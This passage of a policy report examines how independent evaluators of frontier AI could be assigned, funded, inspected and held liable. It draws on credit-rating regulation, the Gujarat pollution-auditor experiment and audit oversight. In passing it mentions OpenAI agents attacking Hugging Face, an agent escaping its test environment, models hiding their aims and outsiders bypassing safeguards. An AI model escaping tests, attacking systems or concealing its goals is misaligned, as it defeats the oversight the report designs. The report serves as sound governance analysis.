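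When the SEC asked for comments in 2011, it explained that Congress wanted the study to cover how an assigning body would set fees and whether it would create moral hazard. For example, investors might check a security less carefully if they thought the government had vouched for its rating. The SEC's *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* records meetings with Fitch, Moody's, Franken and Kroll within about two weeks in early 2012.

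Congress had allowed 24 months for the study, according to JD Supra, but the staff took 29. The staff compared three options, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC could set up a system for assigning rating agencies, strengthen the Rule 17g-5 programme that gives other agencies the hired agency's data, or change how agencies are paid. In one payment model, issuers would pay into an account and bond buyers would decide which agencies received the money.

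Critics of assignment argued that guaranteed work would make agencies careless, and that the board might send a complicated security to an agency with little experience of it. Banks also design a security around a particular agency's method, so they would face delays if they didn't know which agency would rate it. Some thought the plan might violate the agencies' right to free speech. Supporters replied that letting issuers choose had already produced careless ratings, and that assignments would give small agencies the track record they needed to win investors' trust.

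The staff recommended a roundtable instead of choosing one of the three courses. The cover of the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) states that the Commission had "expressed no view" on the contents. The SEC says the roundtable took place on 14 May 2013. One submission proposed that underwriters keep choosing the agency, but that the agency earn its fee over several years and repay some of it if its ratings performed badly. The SEC tightened other rating rules in 2014 but never created an assignment board.

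Several things worked against the board. Section 939F set no deadline for issuing a rule after the study, and the SEC was already behind on many other Dodd-Frank rules. The largest rating agencies opposed the plan. Banks were also selling few new private mortgage securities, which made the problem look less urgent. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. If an AI law only ordered a study of assignment, the idea could stall in the same way.

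### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that assigning auditors can work comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat state, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. Many hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

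The old system already had several of the safeguards that conflict rules provide. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

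The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
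- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's measurements matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below it:

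| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the repeat measurements. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, though the table shows that some false reporting continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting better firms.

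About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the average effect look larger, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. Plants had good reason to fear an honest audit, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

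The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. When accuracy bonuses started a year later, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomize who was eligible. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could win work through a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements, and without repeat measurements a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned.

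An AI authority could copy the assignment of evaluators and the central payment more easily than the repeat measurements. A second team can rerun a hacking test on a saved copy of the model, but no instrument can measure whether a model is inclined to deceive. Duflo and colleagues also raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, so their experiment didn't test whether a permanent administrator could withstand lobbying from the industry that funds it.

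### Who would fund AI evaluation

Anthropic has accepted part of the case for change. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its view that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources", and reports that it is paying Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent. Although this arrangement is meant to be temporary, the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's statement is only about funding, and a developer could pay into a common fund and still insist on choosing its evaluator. The minimum conditions in the open letter that AI researchers signed in September 2026 also let developers hire their own evaluators, though they rule out pay that depends on the findings and significant other business with developers.

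Koivula and Tlaie would also take away the developer's choice of evaluator. Under their plan, leading developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

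Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so part of the bill for evaluating them would fall on the companies that build the data centres. A charge on spending on computing, whether rented or owned, would be fairer. The plan also relies on companies choosing to join. Kalkar and colleagues point to the board that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

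Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a compulsory levy. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Congress requires those companies to fund the board, and the SEC approves its budget. This is a good precedent for collecting money from an industry but not for assigning auditors, because the levy funds the regulator and companies still hire their own auditors. Drug regulation is a closer match. American drug companies have paid fees towards government reviews of their products since 1992, and they can't choose the reviewer.

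The levy would go to a fund administrator, which would assign and pay the evaluators. A separate authority would decide which evaluators were qualified. The administrator would divide the money between five accounts. The amounts below are invented examples for a fund of $60 million a year.

| Account | Use | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Regular evaluations | $36 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents | $9 million |
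| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for training, proficiency tests and methods that everyone can use | $7 million |
| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings | $2 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits | $6 million |

The reserve would pay for checks similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto these checks, so evaluators would know that someone might check their work. The $36 million for regular evaluations could pay for four $900,000 evaluations of each of five developers, twice a year.

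A regulator can also choose the evaluator without managing a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, law firm or accountancy firm. The FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. An AI authority with this power could have ordered a review after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, instead of leaving OpenAI to invite investigators. Such reviews suit specific incidents better than routine testing, since the regulator needs a reason to order one. Kalkar and colleagues note that lawmakers would have to define what reasons are sufficient.

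Insurers might have a stronger interest in accuracy than anyone else, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This association was the first of the TÜV organisations, which now test cars and many other products. An insurer of AI developers could hire evaluators itself, or offer lower premiums to developers that passed an evaluation.

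But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover. If a policy paid at most $500 million and an AI system caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer would bear 1% of the loss, so it would want far less testing than the public would. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they could be global, and that premium discounts would depend on strong liability laws. Insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

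Governments could contribute too. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received money from the US government and vehicle makers, and uses separate committees to oversee and review its research. Public money would make a fund less dependent on developers but more exposed to budget cuts. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but find too little evidence to recommend a funding model.

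### Assigning evaluators to one developer

Suppose five developers pay into the $60 million fund, and the authority has designated eight evaluators for various kinds of work. Developer A is preparing to release a model that needs four evaluations. The administrator first lists the evaluators qualified for each evaluation.

The administrator then checks for conflicts of interest. It removes evaluator 2, which sells advice to developer A; evaluator 5, which helped A develop a training method; and evaluator 8, whose director owns shares in A. Evaluators 3 and 6 have no conflicts, but they are working on developers B and C until next month.

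| Subject | Qualified | No conflict with A | Available now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 2, 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| Deception | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 6 | 4 |
| Governance | 7, 8 | 7 | 7 |

Only three of the eight evaluators remain for four jobs. Evaluator 4 is the only candidate for both cybersecurity and deception, but it has only one free team. The administrator could give evaluator 4 the deception work and wait a month for evaluator 3 to take on cybersecurity. The administrator could also ask a government institute to help, or let evaluator 8 do the job without its director.

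The shortage would also weaken the protection that assignment is meant to provide, because A might work out who will evaluate it and court that evaluator in advance. The evaluator could demand a high fee from the fund unless the administrator had fixed the price, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Suppose each qualified evaluator has a 50% chance of being both available and free of conflicts, independently of the others. With two qualified evaluators for a subject, the administrator would have two candidates only 25% of the time. With seven, it would have at least two 94% of the time.

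The real field is still much smaller than that. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI, and that Apollo had 15 to 20 staff. On that estimate, the team of six that Apollo placed at OpenAI would be at least 30% of its workforce. Evaluators also tend to specialise, so few could replace one another. A fund's grants to newcomers could eventually matter as much as its rules for assigning evaluators.

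### Rewarding good work

An evaluator that gets work regardless of its findings may keep getting it even if it does very little. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can at least drop one that wastes its time. Franken's answer was to let the board consider agencies' past accuracy, and Kalkar and colleagues would similarly make the authority's reviews of an evaluator's work count towards future assignments.

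Suppose two evaluators are available for a cybersecurity job, and they scored 90 and 60 in blind tests on models with planted faults. A lottery weighted by these scores would give the first a 60% chance of the job and the second a 40% chance. Evaluators who did better work would then get more jobs, but neither they nor the developer could predict who would get a particular job. A newcomer without a score could start with an average weight, so that established firms didn't get all the work.

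The weights should depend on tests with known answers. If the administrator rewarded evaluators for agreeing with one another, they might all copy the most respected firm. If it rewarded them for finding faults in real models, they would have a reason to exaggerate. Scoring evaluators on whether they find planted faults avoids both problems, but they might concentrate on the kinds of fault that examiners tend to plant. The administrator could occasionally pay for a second evaluation by a team using different methods to see what the first missed.

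### Who might influence the administrator

If developers can't choose their evaluators, they may try to influence the administrator that does. A handful of rich companies would fund it and could all lobby for the same thing. To limit their influence, Kalkar and colleagues would keep developers and evaluators out of the administrator's governance and have a public body approve its budget. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the assignments, and members would have to withdraw from decisions in which they had a conflict of interest.

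Politicians could also apply pressure. The Straits Times reports that some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because it has ties to Anthropic employees or investors. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. An authority has to be able to examine such ties, but a hostile government could use vague suspicions to keep a critical evaluator from getting any assignments.

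A lottery is hard to manipulate, but it ignores differences in skill that a committee could take into account. The administrator could combine the two by using its judgement to decide which evaluators are eligible, then picking among them at random. It should publish its reasons for leaving anyone out and allow appeals. Lobbyists would then have to influence a written decision that others could challenge.

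### Skill and delay

Developers know their own systems best, and sometimes know which evaluator is most likely to find a flaw. An administrator could easily assign a biology expert to evaluate a model whose main danger was hacking. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, as the first filter in the example does. Kalkar and colleagues would ask evaluators to submit a work plan with their bids, and would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. The developer could object to an evaluator that lacked a necessary skill or had a documented conflict of interest, but it couldn't name a replacement. It could still hire other evaluators for its own purposes, just as issuers could have bought extra ratings under Franken's plan.

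Bidding takes time, and a developer close to a release may not want to wait. If the administrator needed 15 business days to collect and compare bids and ten to settle objections, an evaluation lasting 20 business days would finish nine weeks after the request. The administrator could avoid most of this delay by assigning evaluators for a year at a time, before anyone knew when a model would be ready. Contracts and security checks would then already be in place, leaving only the evaluation. The administrator would have to rotate these evaluators before they grew too close to the developer.

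A strict deadline for evaluators could do harm. Under the American drug fee system, the government promises companies it will try to finish reviews by certain dates. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though the regulator disputed their analysis. An AI law could count the evaluator's time only from when the developer has provided all the required access, so that the developer could not use it up by stalling.

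Assignment therefore depends on a legal right of access. If every assigned evaluator had that right, a developer would gain little by obstructing one, because the administrator could send another. Evaluation would also have to be mandatory. Illinois already requires yearly audits, so its legislators would only need to add a fund and a body to make the assignments. A developer in California could decline to be evaluated if it disliked its assigned evaluator.

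## Inspection, penalties and liability after licensing

An authority has to find out whether licensed firms do good work, no matter who chooses and pays the evaluator. It can't repeat every evaluation, and doing so would replace the evaluator's judgement with its own. Financial regulators, who have the same problem, check whether an assessor followed its own procedures and whether its files support its conclusions. They also make rating agencies publish how past ratings turned out.

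### The SEC's yearly examinations

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the SEC to examine every registered rating agency at least once a year. A new Office of Credit Ratings took over this work in June 2012. Under the statute, examiners must review whether each agency follows its own policies and methods, how it manages conflicts of interest, and its ethics policies, internal controls and governance. They also review the compliance officer's work, the handling of complaints and the rules for staff who leave. When examiners find a fault, they recommend a remedy but do not change the rating.

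Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, describes serious faults among the findings published in 2015. One of the three large agencies had entered the terms of a deal wrongly, overlooked the mistake in later reviews and issued several wrong ratings. Senior staff had also changed rating committees' decisions, against the agency's own procedures. Another large agency learned of errors in many of the outside models it used but did not work out how they affected its ratings.

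Other findings look more like carelessness. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reports that a small agency made a rating but forgot to publish it, and found out four months later when an investor asked. A large agency had so many deals that it had not properly reviewed the terms of each one. Sidley's *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024) reports that a small agency failed to protect confidential documents from unauthorised access. A similar failure at an AI evaluator could expose instructions for making a pathogen.

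### Published track records

Each American credit rating agency must publish tables showing what happened to its ratings over one, three and ten years. For every grade, the tables give the share of borrowers that kept the grade, moved to another, defaulted, or had their rating withdrawn. The SEC prescribes the format and a minimum definition of default, so an agency can't improve its record by calling a missed payment something else. Agencies in the EU send similar data to ESMA, which publishes it in a central database.

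Default rates should rise as grades fall. If 1% of companies rated BBB defaulted within three years but only 0.5% of those rated BB, a lower grade, did so, the agency would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The tables of default rates let anyone check this without knowing how the agency reached its ratings. But the tables cover only past defaults, and a long boom can make poor methods look good, as happened with mortgage securities.

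### ESMA and the audit regulator

ESMA concentrates on the agencies and practices that seem riskiest, and doesn't have to examine every agency each year. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect offices without warning. If it suspects a breach, an independent investigating officer prepares the case and ESMA's board then decides it. The regulation sets a range of fines for each kind of breach and caps the total at 20% of the agency's yearly turnover. An agency that profited from the breach must pay at least as much as it gained, up to the cap.

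The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, comes closer to checking judgement. It inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read parts of the file and question the team to assess whether the auditors gathered enough evidence to justify their opinion. A lack of evidence in the file does not prove that the client's accounts were wrong, and inspectors don't prepare new accounts to find out.

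In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors pick riskier audits more often. The PCAOB's reports name the accounting firm but not the client, and criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes them within a year.

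There is some evidence that inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors open to PCAOB inspection warned more often that a client might fail than those whose governments kept inspectors out. Inspection works best if firms don't know which files inspectors will choose. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and used them to improve the files.

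### Four cases

Egan-Jones lost two classes of its registration in 2013 because of claims in its 2008 application. It had claimed 150 outstanding ratings of issuers of asset-backed securities and 50 of governments, and said it had issued such ratings since 1995. The SEC found that it had not published any. By its own account, Egan-Jones did not reapply until October 2025. *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that after the SEC refused the application, the firm hired a former branch chief from the SEC office that examines rating agencies.

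S&P's case concerned securities backed by commercial property loans. In 2011 it told investors it was using one method to judge whether borrowers could meet their payments, but used a different one for eight deals. It later published misleading research to show that its new standards could withstand another Great Depression. In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay the SEC and two states $77 million and to stop rating new deals of the main type for a year. It kept its registration and continued to rate everything else.

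ESMA fined three Fitch companies about €5.1 million in 2019 for conflicts of interest. An investor who indirectly owned a fifth of them also sat on the boards of companies that Fitch rated. Fitch should have disclosed this next to its existing ratings of those companies and refused to issue new ones. ESMA did not have to show that any rating was too high, which makes a conflict-of-interest rule much easier to enforce than a duty to be accurate.

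The Hong Kong case was about what a licence covers. In July 2011 Moody's published a report that counted "red flags" at 61 Chinese companies, and some of their shares fell sharply. The SFC found mistakes and poor explanations in the report and fined Moody's HK$23 million, which a tribunal cut to HK$11 million. Moody's argued that its licence did not cover the report because the report was not a credit rating. Hong Kong's highest court ruled against Moody's in 2018 because the firm had published the report in the course of its rating business.

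Evaluators publish a lot of research besides their formal reports. An authority should be able to act if an evaluator gives a developer a critical official report and then writes a misleadingly positive article about the same model. The authority should have no say over research unrelated to licensed work.

### Small penalties and hidden names

Partnoy complains that neither the agencies nor the officials responsible faced discipline for any of the anonymous findings published in 2015. Bradshaw (2021), writing as a law student in *Credit Rating Agencies*, also concludes that the SEC's examination office neither deters misconduct nor enforces the rules. Maine (2020) reports in *SEC issues credit rating reports on NRSRO activities, examination results* that the SEC has said agencies made some improvements after examinations. But readers can't check whether a particular agency improved if the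 findings don't name it.

The SEC's reports identify rating agencies only as "larger" or "smaller". According to Carrier Management, the SEC said in its 2013 report that one large and five smaller agencies had not followed their own methods, and that all three large agencies had kept inadequate records. Partnoy requested the names under the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC refused. He argues that Congress wanted the names published, but the statute is less clear than he suggests. As quoted by SEC staff, it requires a summary of essential findings "as deemed appropriate by the Commission".

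Anonymity may encourage credit rating agencies to be open with examiners, and naming a firm for every missing document would be unfair. But anonymity also prevents investors from avoiding a careless agency. So few firms do each kind of AI evaluation that readers could often guess which one a report describes, and they might guess wrong. An authority could give an evaluator a few months to fix a minor fault, and name the firm if it doesn't. It should name the firm at once if the fault could have changed a conclusion that someone is relying on.

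The largest penalties came from prosecutors, years after the ratings in question. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states over its ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle similar claims. Each payment was roughly a quarter of the parent company's yearly revenue.

The SEC's fines have been much smaller and have often punished conduct that is easy to prove. In September 2024 six rating agencies agreed to pay a combined total of more than $49 million for failing to keep work messages that staff sent on personal phones. S&P and Moody's paid $20 million each. Records matter because examiners can't review deleted messages, but a regulator that mainly punishes bad record-keeping will teach firms to keep good records and may not improve their judgement.

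### Free speech and expert liability

Private lawsuits can add to a regulator's penalties. American credit rating agencies have often defended themselves by arguing that ratings are opinions, which the Constitution protects as free speech. This defence can protect honest criticism. In 1999 an appeals court rejected a Colorado school district's claim against Moody's over an unsolicited, unfavourable opinion of its bonds. But in 2009 a judge ruled, in a case over a complex investment vehicle, that the protection did not cover ratings shown only to a select group of investors. In 2012 the same court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the agencies had not believed their own ratings. The parties settled before trial.

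An AI evaluator would have a good claim to this protection for a published opinion of a released model, but probably a weaker one for a confidential report that a developer had commissioned for a regulator.

In 2010 Congress tried another way to make rating agencies liable. The Dodd-Frank Act repealed an SEC rule that had exempted registered rating agencies from section 11 of the Securities Act. Under section 11, investors can sue an expert whose statement in the official documents for a new security turns out to be false, unless the expert proves that it investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the statement.

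Experts must consent to the use of their statements, and the rating agencies refused. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out of their documents. But SEC rules required sellers of publicly offered asset-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, so they couldn't sell without the agencies' consent.

The freeze began as soon as the law took effect. On 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed it, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not object if it left out the ratings. The permission was due to expire the following January, but the staff extended it indefinitely, so the agencies still did not face liability even though their exemption had been repealed.

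Partnoy thinks the SEC gave in too soon, and that the market might have adapted and become fairer. The SEC feared the market would stop working, and nobody knows who was right. Partnoy found no case in which an agency outside the SEC's register had been held liable under section 11, even though those agencies had never had the exemption. The agencies' fear may have been exaggerated, or investors may have had few chances to sue. The agencies could hold out because issuers had nowhere else to go. If a law suddenly required AI evaluations and imposed heavy liability, a few evaluators could put the same pressure on the authority. A new duty should start small and give evaluators time to buy insurance.

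More legal risk may also make assessors too cautious. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that after the Dodd-Frank Act, credit rating agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings. Partnoy doubts that regulation was the reason. If he is wrong, evaluators might respond to liability by calling every model dangerous, and developers would learn to ignore them.

### The European liability rule

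Since 2013, investors and issuers in the EU have been able to claim damages from a credit rating agency that broke the regulation intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. An investor must also show that they reasonably relied on the rating when deciding to buy, keep or sell. National law decides what terms such as "gross negligence" mean.

An investor therefore cannot win damages just by proving that a rating was wrong. Suppose an agency rated a company highly while secretly letting its salespeople sit on the rating committee, and the company defaulted. An investor would have to find out about the salespeople, prove that they affected the rating and show that the rating influenced the decision to buy. Few investors have the documents to do this. The European Commission had proposed making agencies disprove some of these points, but legislators left most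 of the burden on investors. Successful claims appear to be very rare.

People harmed by AI could find it even harder to bring a claim under a rule that requires them to have relied on the evaluation. A hospital patient, for example, may never have seen the evaluation of the model that injured them. A law could instead require proof only that the evaluator's gross negligence helped to cause the harm. The court would need access to the evaluator's full records.

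### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

Some scholars, including Partnoy, have argued that financial gatekeepers such as auditors and rating agencies should pay for harm even if they were not careless, usually up to a cap. Under this rule, called strict liability, courts don't have to decide how careful an assessor should have been. Langenbucher (2026) argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that strict liability would be a poor fit for AI evaluators. Her paper covers all private firms that check whether AI complies with the law, most of which don't test frontier models.

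She points out that accountants share settled terms, while experts still disagree about what makes an AI system "fair" or "explainable". AI laws are also new and vague. The outcome of a lawsuit is hard to predict, so insurance would be expensive and evaluators would recommend more precautions than necessary. Evaluators also see only part of the system. An evaluator that has checked a hiring tool for bias can't cheaply prevent a security failure in it, but the public may assume the certificate covers both.

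Langenbucher uses a case about breast implants to show how unpredictable liability can be. The French manufacturer PIP secretly filled its implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had checked PIP as a notified body under EU law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, and left civil liability to national courts. German judges found that TÜV had done its duty, while French judges found it negligent, which allowed thousands of women to seek compensation. The EU changed its rules to require unannounced visits, which might have exposed the fraud.

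She would rather rely on accreditation and independence rules. Evaluators would publish their methods, and each company's result would be a short certificate or score. A committee at the developer, similar to a company's audit committee, would help lawyers, engineers and evaluators understand one another.

Her argument is strong against strict liability, especially for tests of deception, where a careful evaluator can easily be wrong. It is much weaker against negligence liability. Courts can tell whether an evaluator invented a result or ignored log evidence that an agent had escaped its test environment, even if they can't define a perfect deception test. Langenbucher also observes that new evaluators have little reputation to lose and may gain clients by being lenient, which is a good reason to keep some threat of damages.

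### Immunity for evaluators

The Great American AI Act draft would go much further than dropping strict liability, by shielding licensed evaluators from most lawsuits. Without this protection, good evaluators might leave the field, because an AI accident could cause billions of dollars of damage that no small evaluator could pay for or insure against. A rich developer could also ruin an evaluator by suing over an unfavourable report, even with no chance of winning.

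Immunity would leave loss of the licence as the main sanction. That threat deters leniency only if the authority is likely both to discover a bad report and to act on it. In the earlier invented example, honesty cost an assessor $3 million on average because the client might leave. Suppose the assessor's licence is worth $20 million in future profit. The table shows how likely discovery must be for the expected cost of leniency to match that of honesty.

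| Chance that the authority revokes the licence after discovery | Discovery needed with immunity | Discovery needed if the evaluator also pays $10 million in damages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 10% | Leniency always pays | 25% |

If the authority rarely revokes licences, immunity removes most of the deterrent. An evaluator certain to be caught would then lose only $2 million on average. One that plans to close or leave the market has even less to lose.

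A narrower immunity would protect honest evaluators nearly as well. It could bar developers from suing over findings made in good faith, and cap damages for ordinary mistakes at a small multiple of the evaluator's fee. An evaluator that knowingly misstates a result or is grossly negligent should have no immunity.

### Measuring evaluators without waiting for a catastrophe

An authority can discover poor work by repeating some tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A single repeat proves little. If an evaluator reports that a model completed nine of 20 hacking tasks and the repeat gives 14, chance could easily explain the gap. Bias is easier to detect across many repeats, because about half should make the model look more dangerous than the original test did if the evaluator is unbiased. If 17 out of 20 did so, chance would be a poor explanation, since honest errors would produce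 a result that lopsided less than once in 700 attempts.

The repeat evaluation must use the same model version and harness as the original. A later team with better tools may find dangers that nobody could have found at the time. The authority should tell the original evaluator about these dangers, but they are not evidence of bad work.

Smaller failures can partly replace the missing record of catastrophes. Evaluators could grade each of a model's safeguards, and the authority could publish how many in each grade outsiders later got around. In this invented example, the grades come out in the right order:

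| Grade | Safeguards graded | Bypassed within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| Moderate | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Weak | 20 | 15 (75%) |

If 45% of the safeguards that another evaluator graded strong had failed, customers and the authority would have good reason to doubt its grades. The comparison would need to account for attackers spending more time on popular models. It also depends on a clear record of what each grade covered. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding limited to a stated version of a system and stated uses and conditions. Without that limit, an evaluator could be blamed for a feature that the developer added later.

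An evaluator may be good at judging safeguards but poor at detecting a model that hides its aims. To assess how well evaluators detect deception, the authority would have to rely more on planted faults and on incidents inside developers. After an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, it could look up every earlier evaluation of the models involved. Evaluators that had warned of the danger would deserve credit, and any whose logs contained signs of it would have to explain why their reports did not mention them.

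Working papers can reveal poor evaluations even if no incident follows. An inspector could compare the plan with the report and look for planned tests that the report omits or conclusions that the records don't support. Some files run to thousands of pages of model output, so inspectors would have to sample them, and they should choose the sample themselves. If the evaluator used AI agents to read the logs, a person should read some of the same pages to see what the agents missed.

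The authority could also count how often a second evaluator overturns an important finding. The second evaluator may be wrong, so a panel with access to both files should settle the dispute before the authority counts a reversal. The count should include findings that overstated risk as well as those that understated it, or evaluators would learn that they can overstate risk without penalty. It should exclude findings that the panel could not resolve, because punishing evaluators for them would discourage evaluators from taking on the hardest questions.

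### When the authority can't afford to revoke

This evidence is of little use if the authority is afraid to act on it. Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for fear of leaving too few. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the big firms from five to four. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed not to put it on trial in return for $456 million and a promise to reform. A conviction could have destroyed the firm. Similarly, the SEC has revoked the registration of Egan-Jones, a rating agency few issuers depend on, for some classes of ratings, but it has never revoked the registration of any of the three big agencies.

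AI evaluators are tiny by comparison but could be just as hard to replace. Suppose two licensed firms can test for deception, and the law requires six developers to have their models tested for it twice a year. Each firm does six tests a year. If the authority revoked one firm's licence, the other would have to double its work at once, or some developers would miss the legal deadline through no fault of their own. The authority might have to let them release models untested. An evaluator that knew this would have less to fear from a bad inspection.

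Milder penalties would be easier to use. The authority could suspend a firm from one kind of test, or bar the person who signed a dishonest report. It could also make a second evaluator review the firm's next few reports at the firm's expense. Fines should be large enough to cancel the profit from a lenient report, though a fine on a nonprofit may fall mainly on its donors.

The authority could also prepare for revocations by paying a government institute to keep a small team ready to take over unfinished tests, and by requiring every evaluator to keep records that another team could use. Developers would have to give the replacement the same access as the original evaluator. The law could extend a developer's deadline by a few weeks, as long as the developer held back the new model until the replacement had finished.

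## Recognition of evaluators across borders

An authority can inspect or suspend an evaluator only if it has legal power over that firm, which may be in another country. Suppose in 2028 an evaluator in London tests a new model for a developer in San Francisco. The developer wants to use the evaluator's report in its yearly audit under Illinois law and to show that it follows the EU's Code of Practice. With the developer's consent, the evaluator also wants to send the report to California as part of its own application to become an independent verification organization (IVO).

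### Where an authority's power could come from

Britain could claim authority because the evaluator works there. British officials could visit its office and, with a court order, take its records. But Britain might not want to spend much on checking a report that matters mostly to Americans, and the evaluator could move to a country with weaker rules.

California could claim authority because the developer is based there. One government could then oversee both the developer and everyone who assesses it. But a frontier developer employs many Californians and pays a lot of tax, so the state may be reluctant to impose burdens on it.

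Illinois and the EU could act because the developer offers its model to people there, and the model might harm them. The AI Act applies to foreign developers on this ground. American states have some of this power too. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. But developers offer frontier models almost everywhere, so dozens of governments could each require the London evaluator to get its own license from them.

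A government could instead require evaluators to be licensed only when someone relies on their findings to comply with its laws. Credit rating law mostly works this way. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) noted that most rating agencies were headquartered outside the EU. The EU could not easily control an agency in New York, but it could tell European banks, insurers and pension funds which ratings counted under its financial rules. The preamble adds that the law should not affect how anyone else uses ratings. American registration is voluntary and likewise matters mainly where a financial rule relies on ratings.

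If AI laws took the same approach, Illinois could regulate the London evaluator only when a developer used its work in an Illinois audit. Academics could publish their own tests without permission. But developers often rely on evaluations informally. If the San Francisco company released its model worldwide because the London report was reassuring, but never gave the report to an authority, no government could regulate the evaluator on this basis. A law could narrow this gap by requiring developers to list every outside evaluation they considered before a release.

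### Endorsement by an EU affiliate

Large rating groups have companies in many countries. The EU lets a registered agency endorse ratings that an affiliate produces abroad. The conditions are in the regulation, and ESMA's *Guidelines on the application of the endorsement regime under Article 4(3)* (2019) explain how to meet them:

1. ESMA checks that the affiliate's home country authorises and supervises rating agencies and stops officials from interfering with ratings. ESMA also needs a cooperation agreement with the regulator there.
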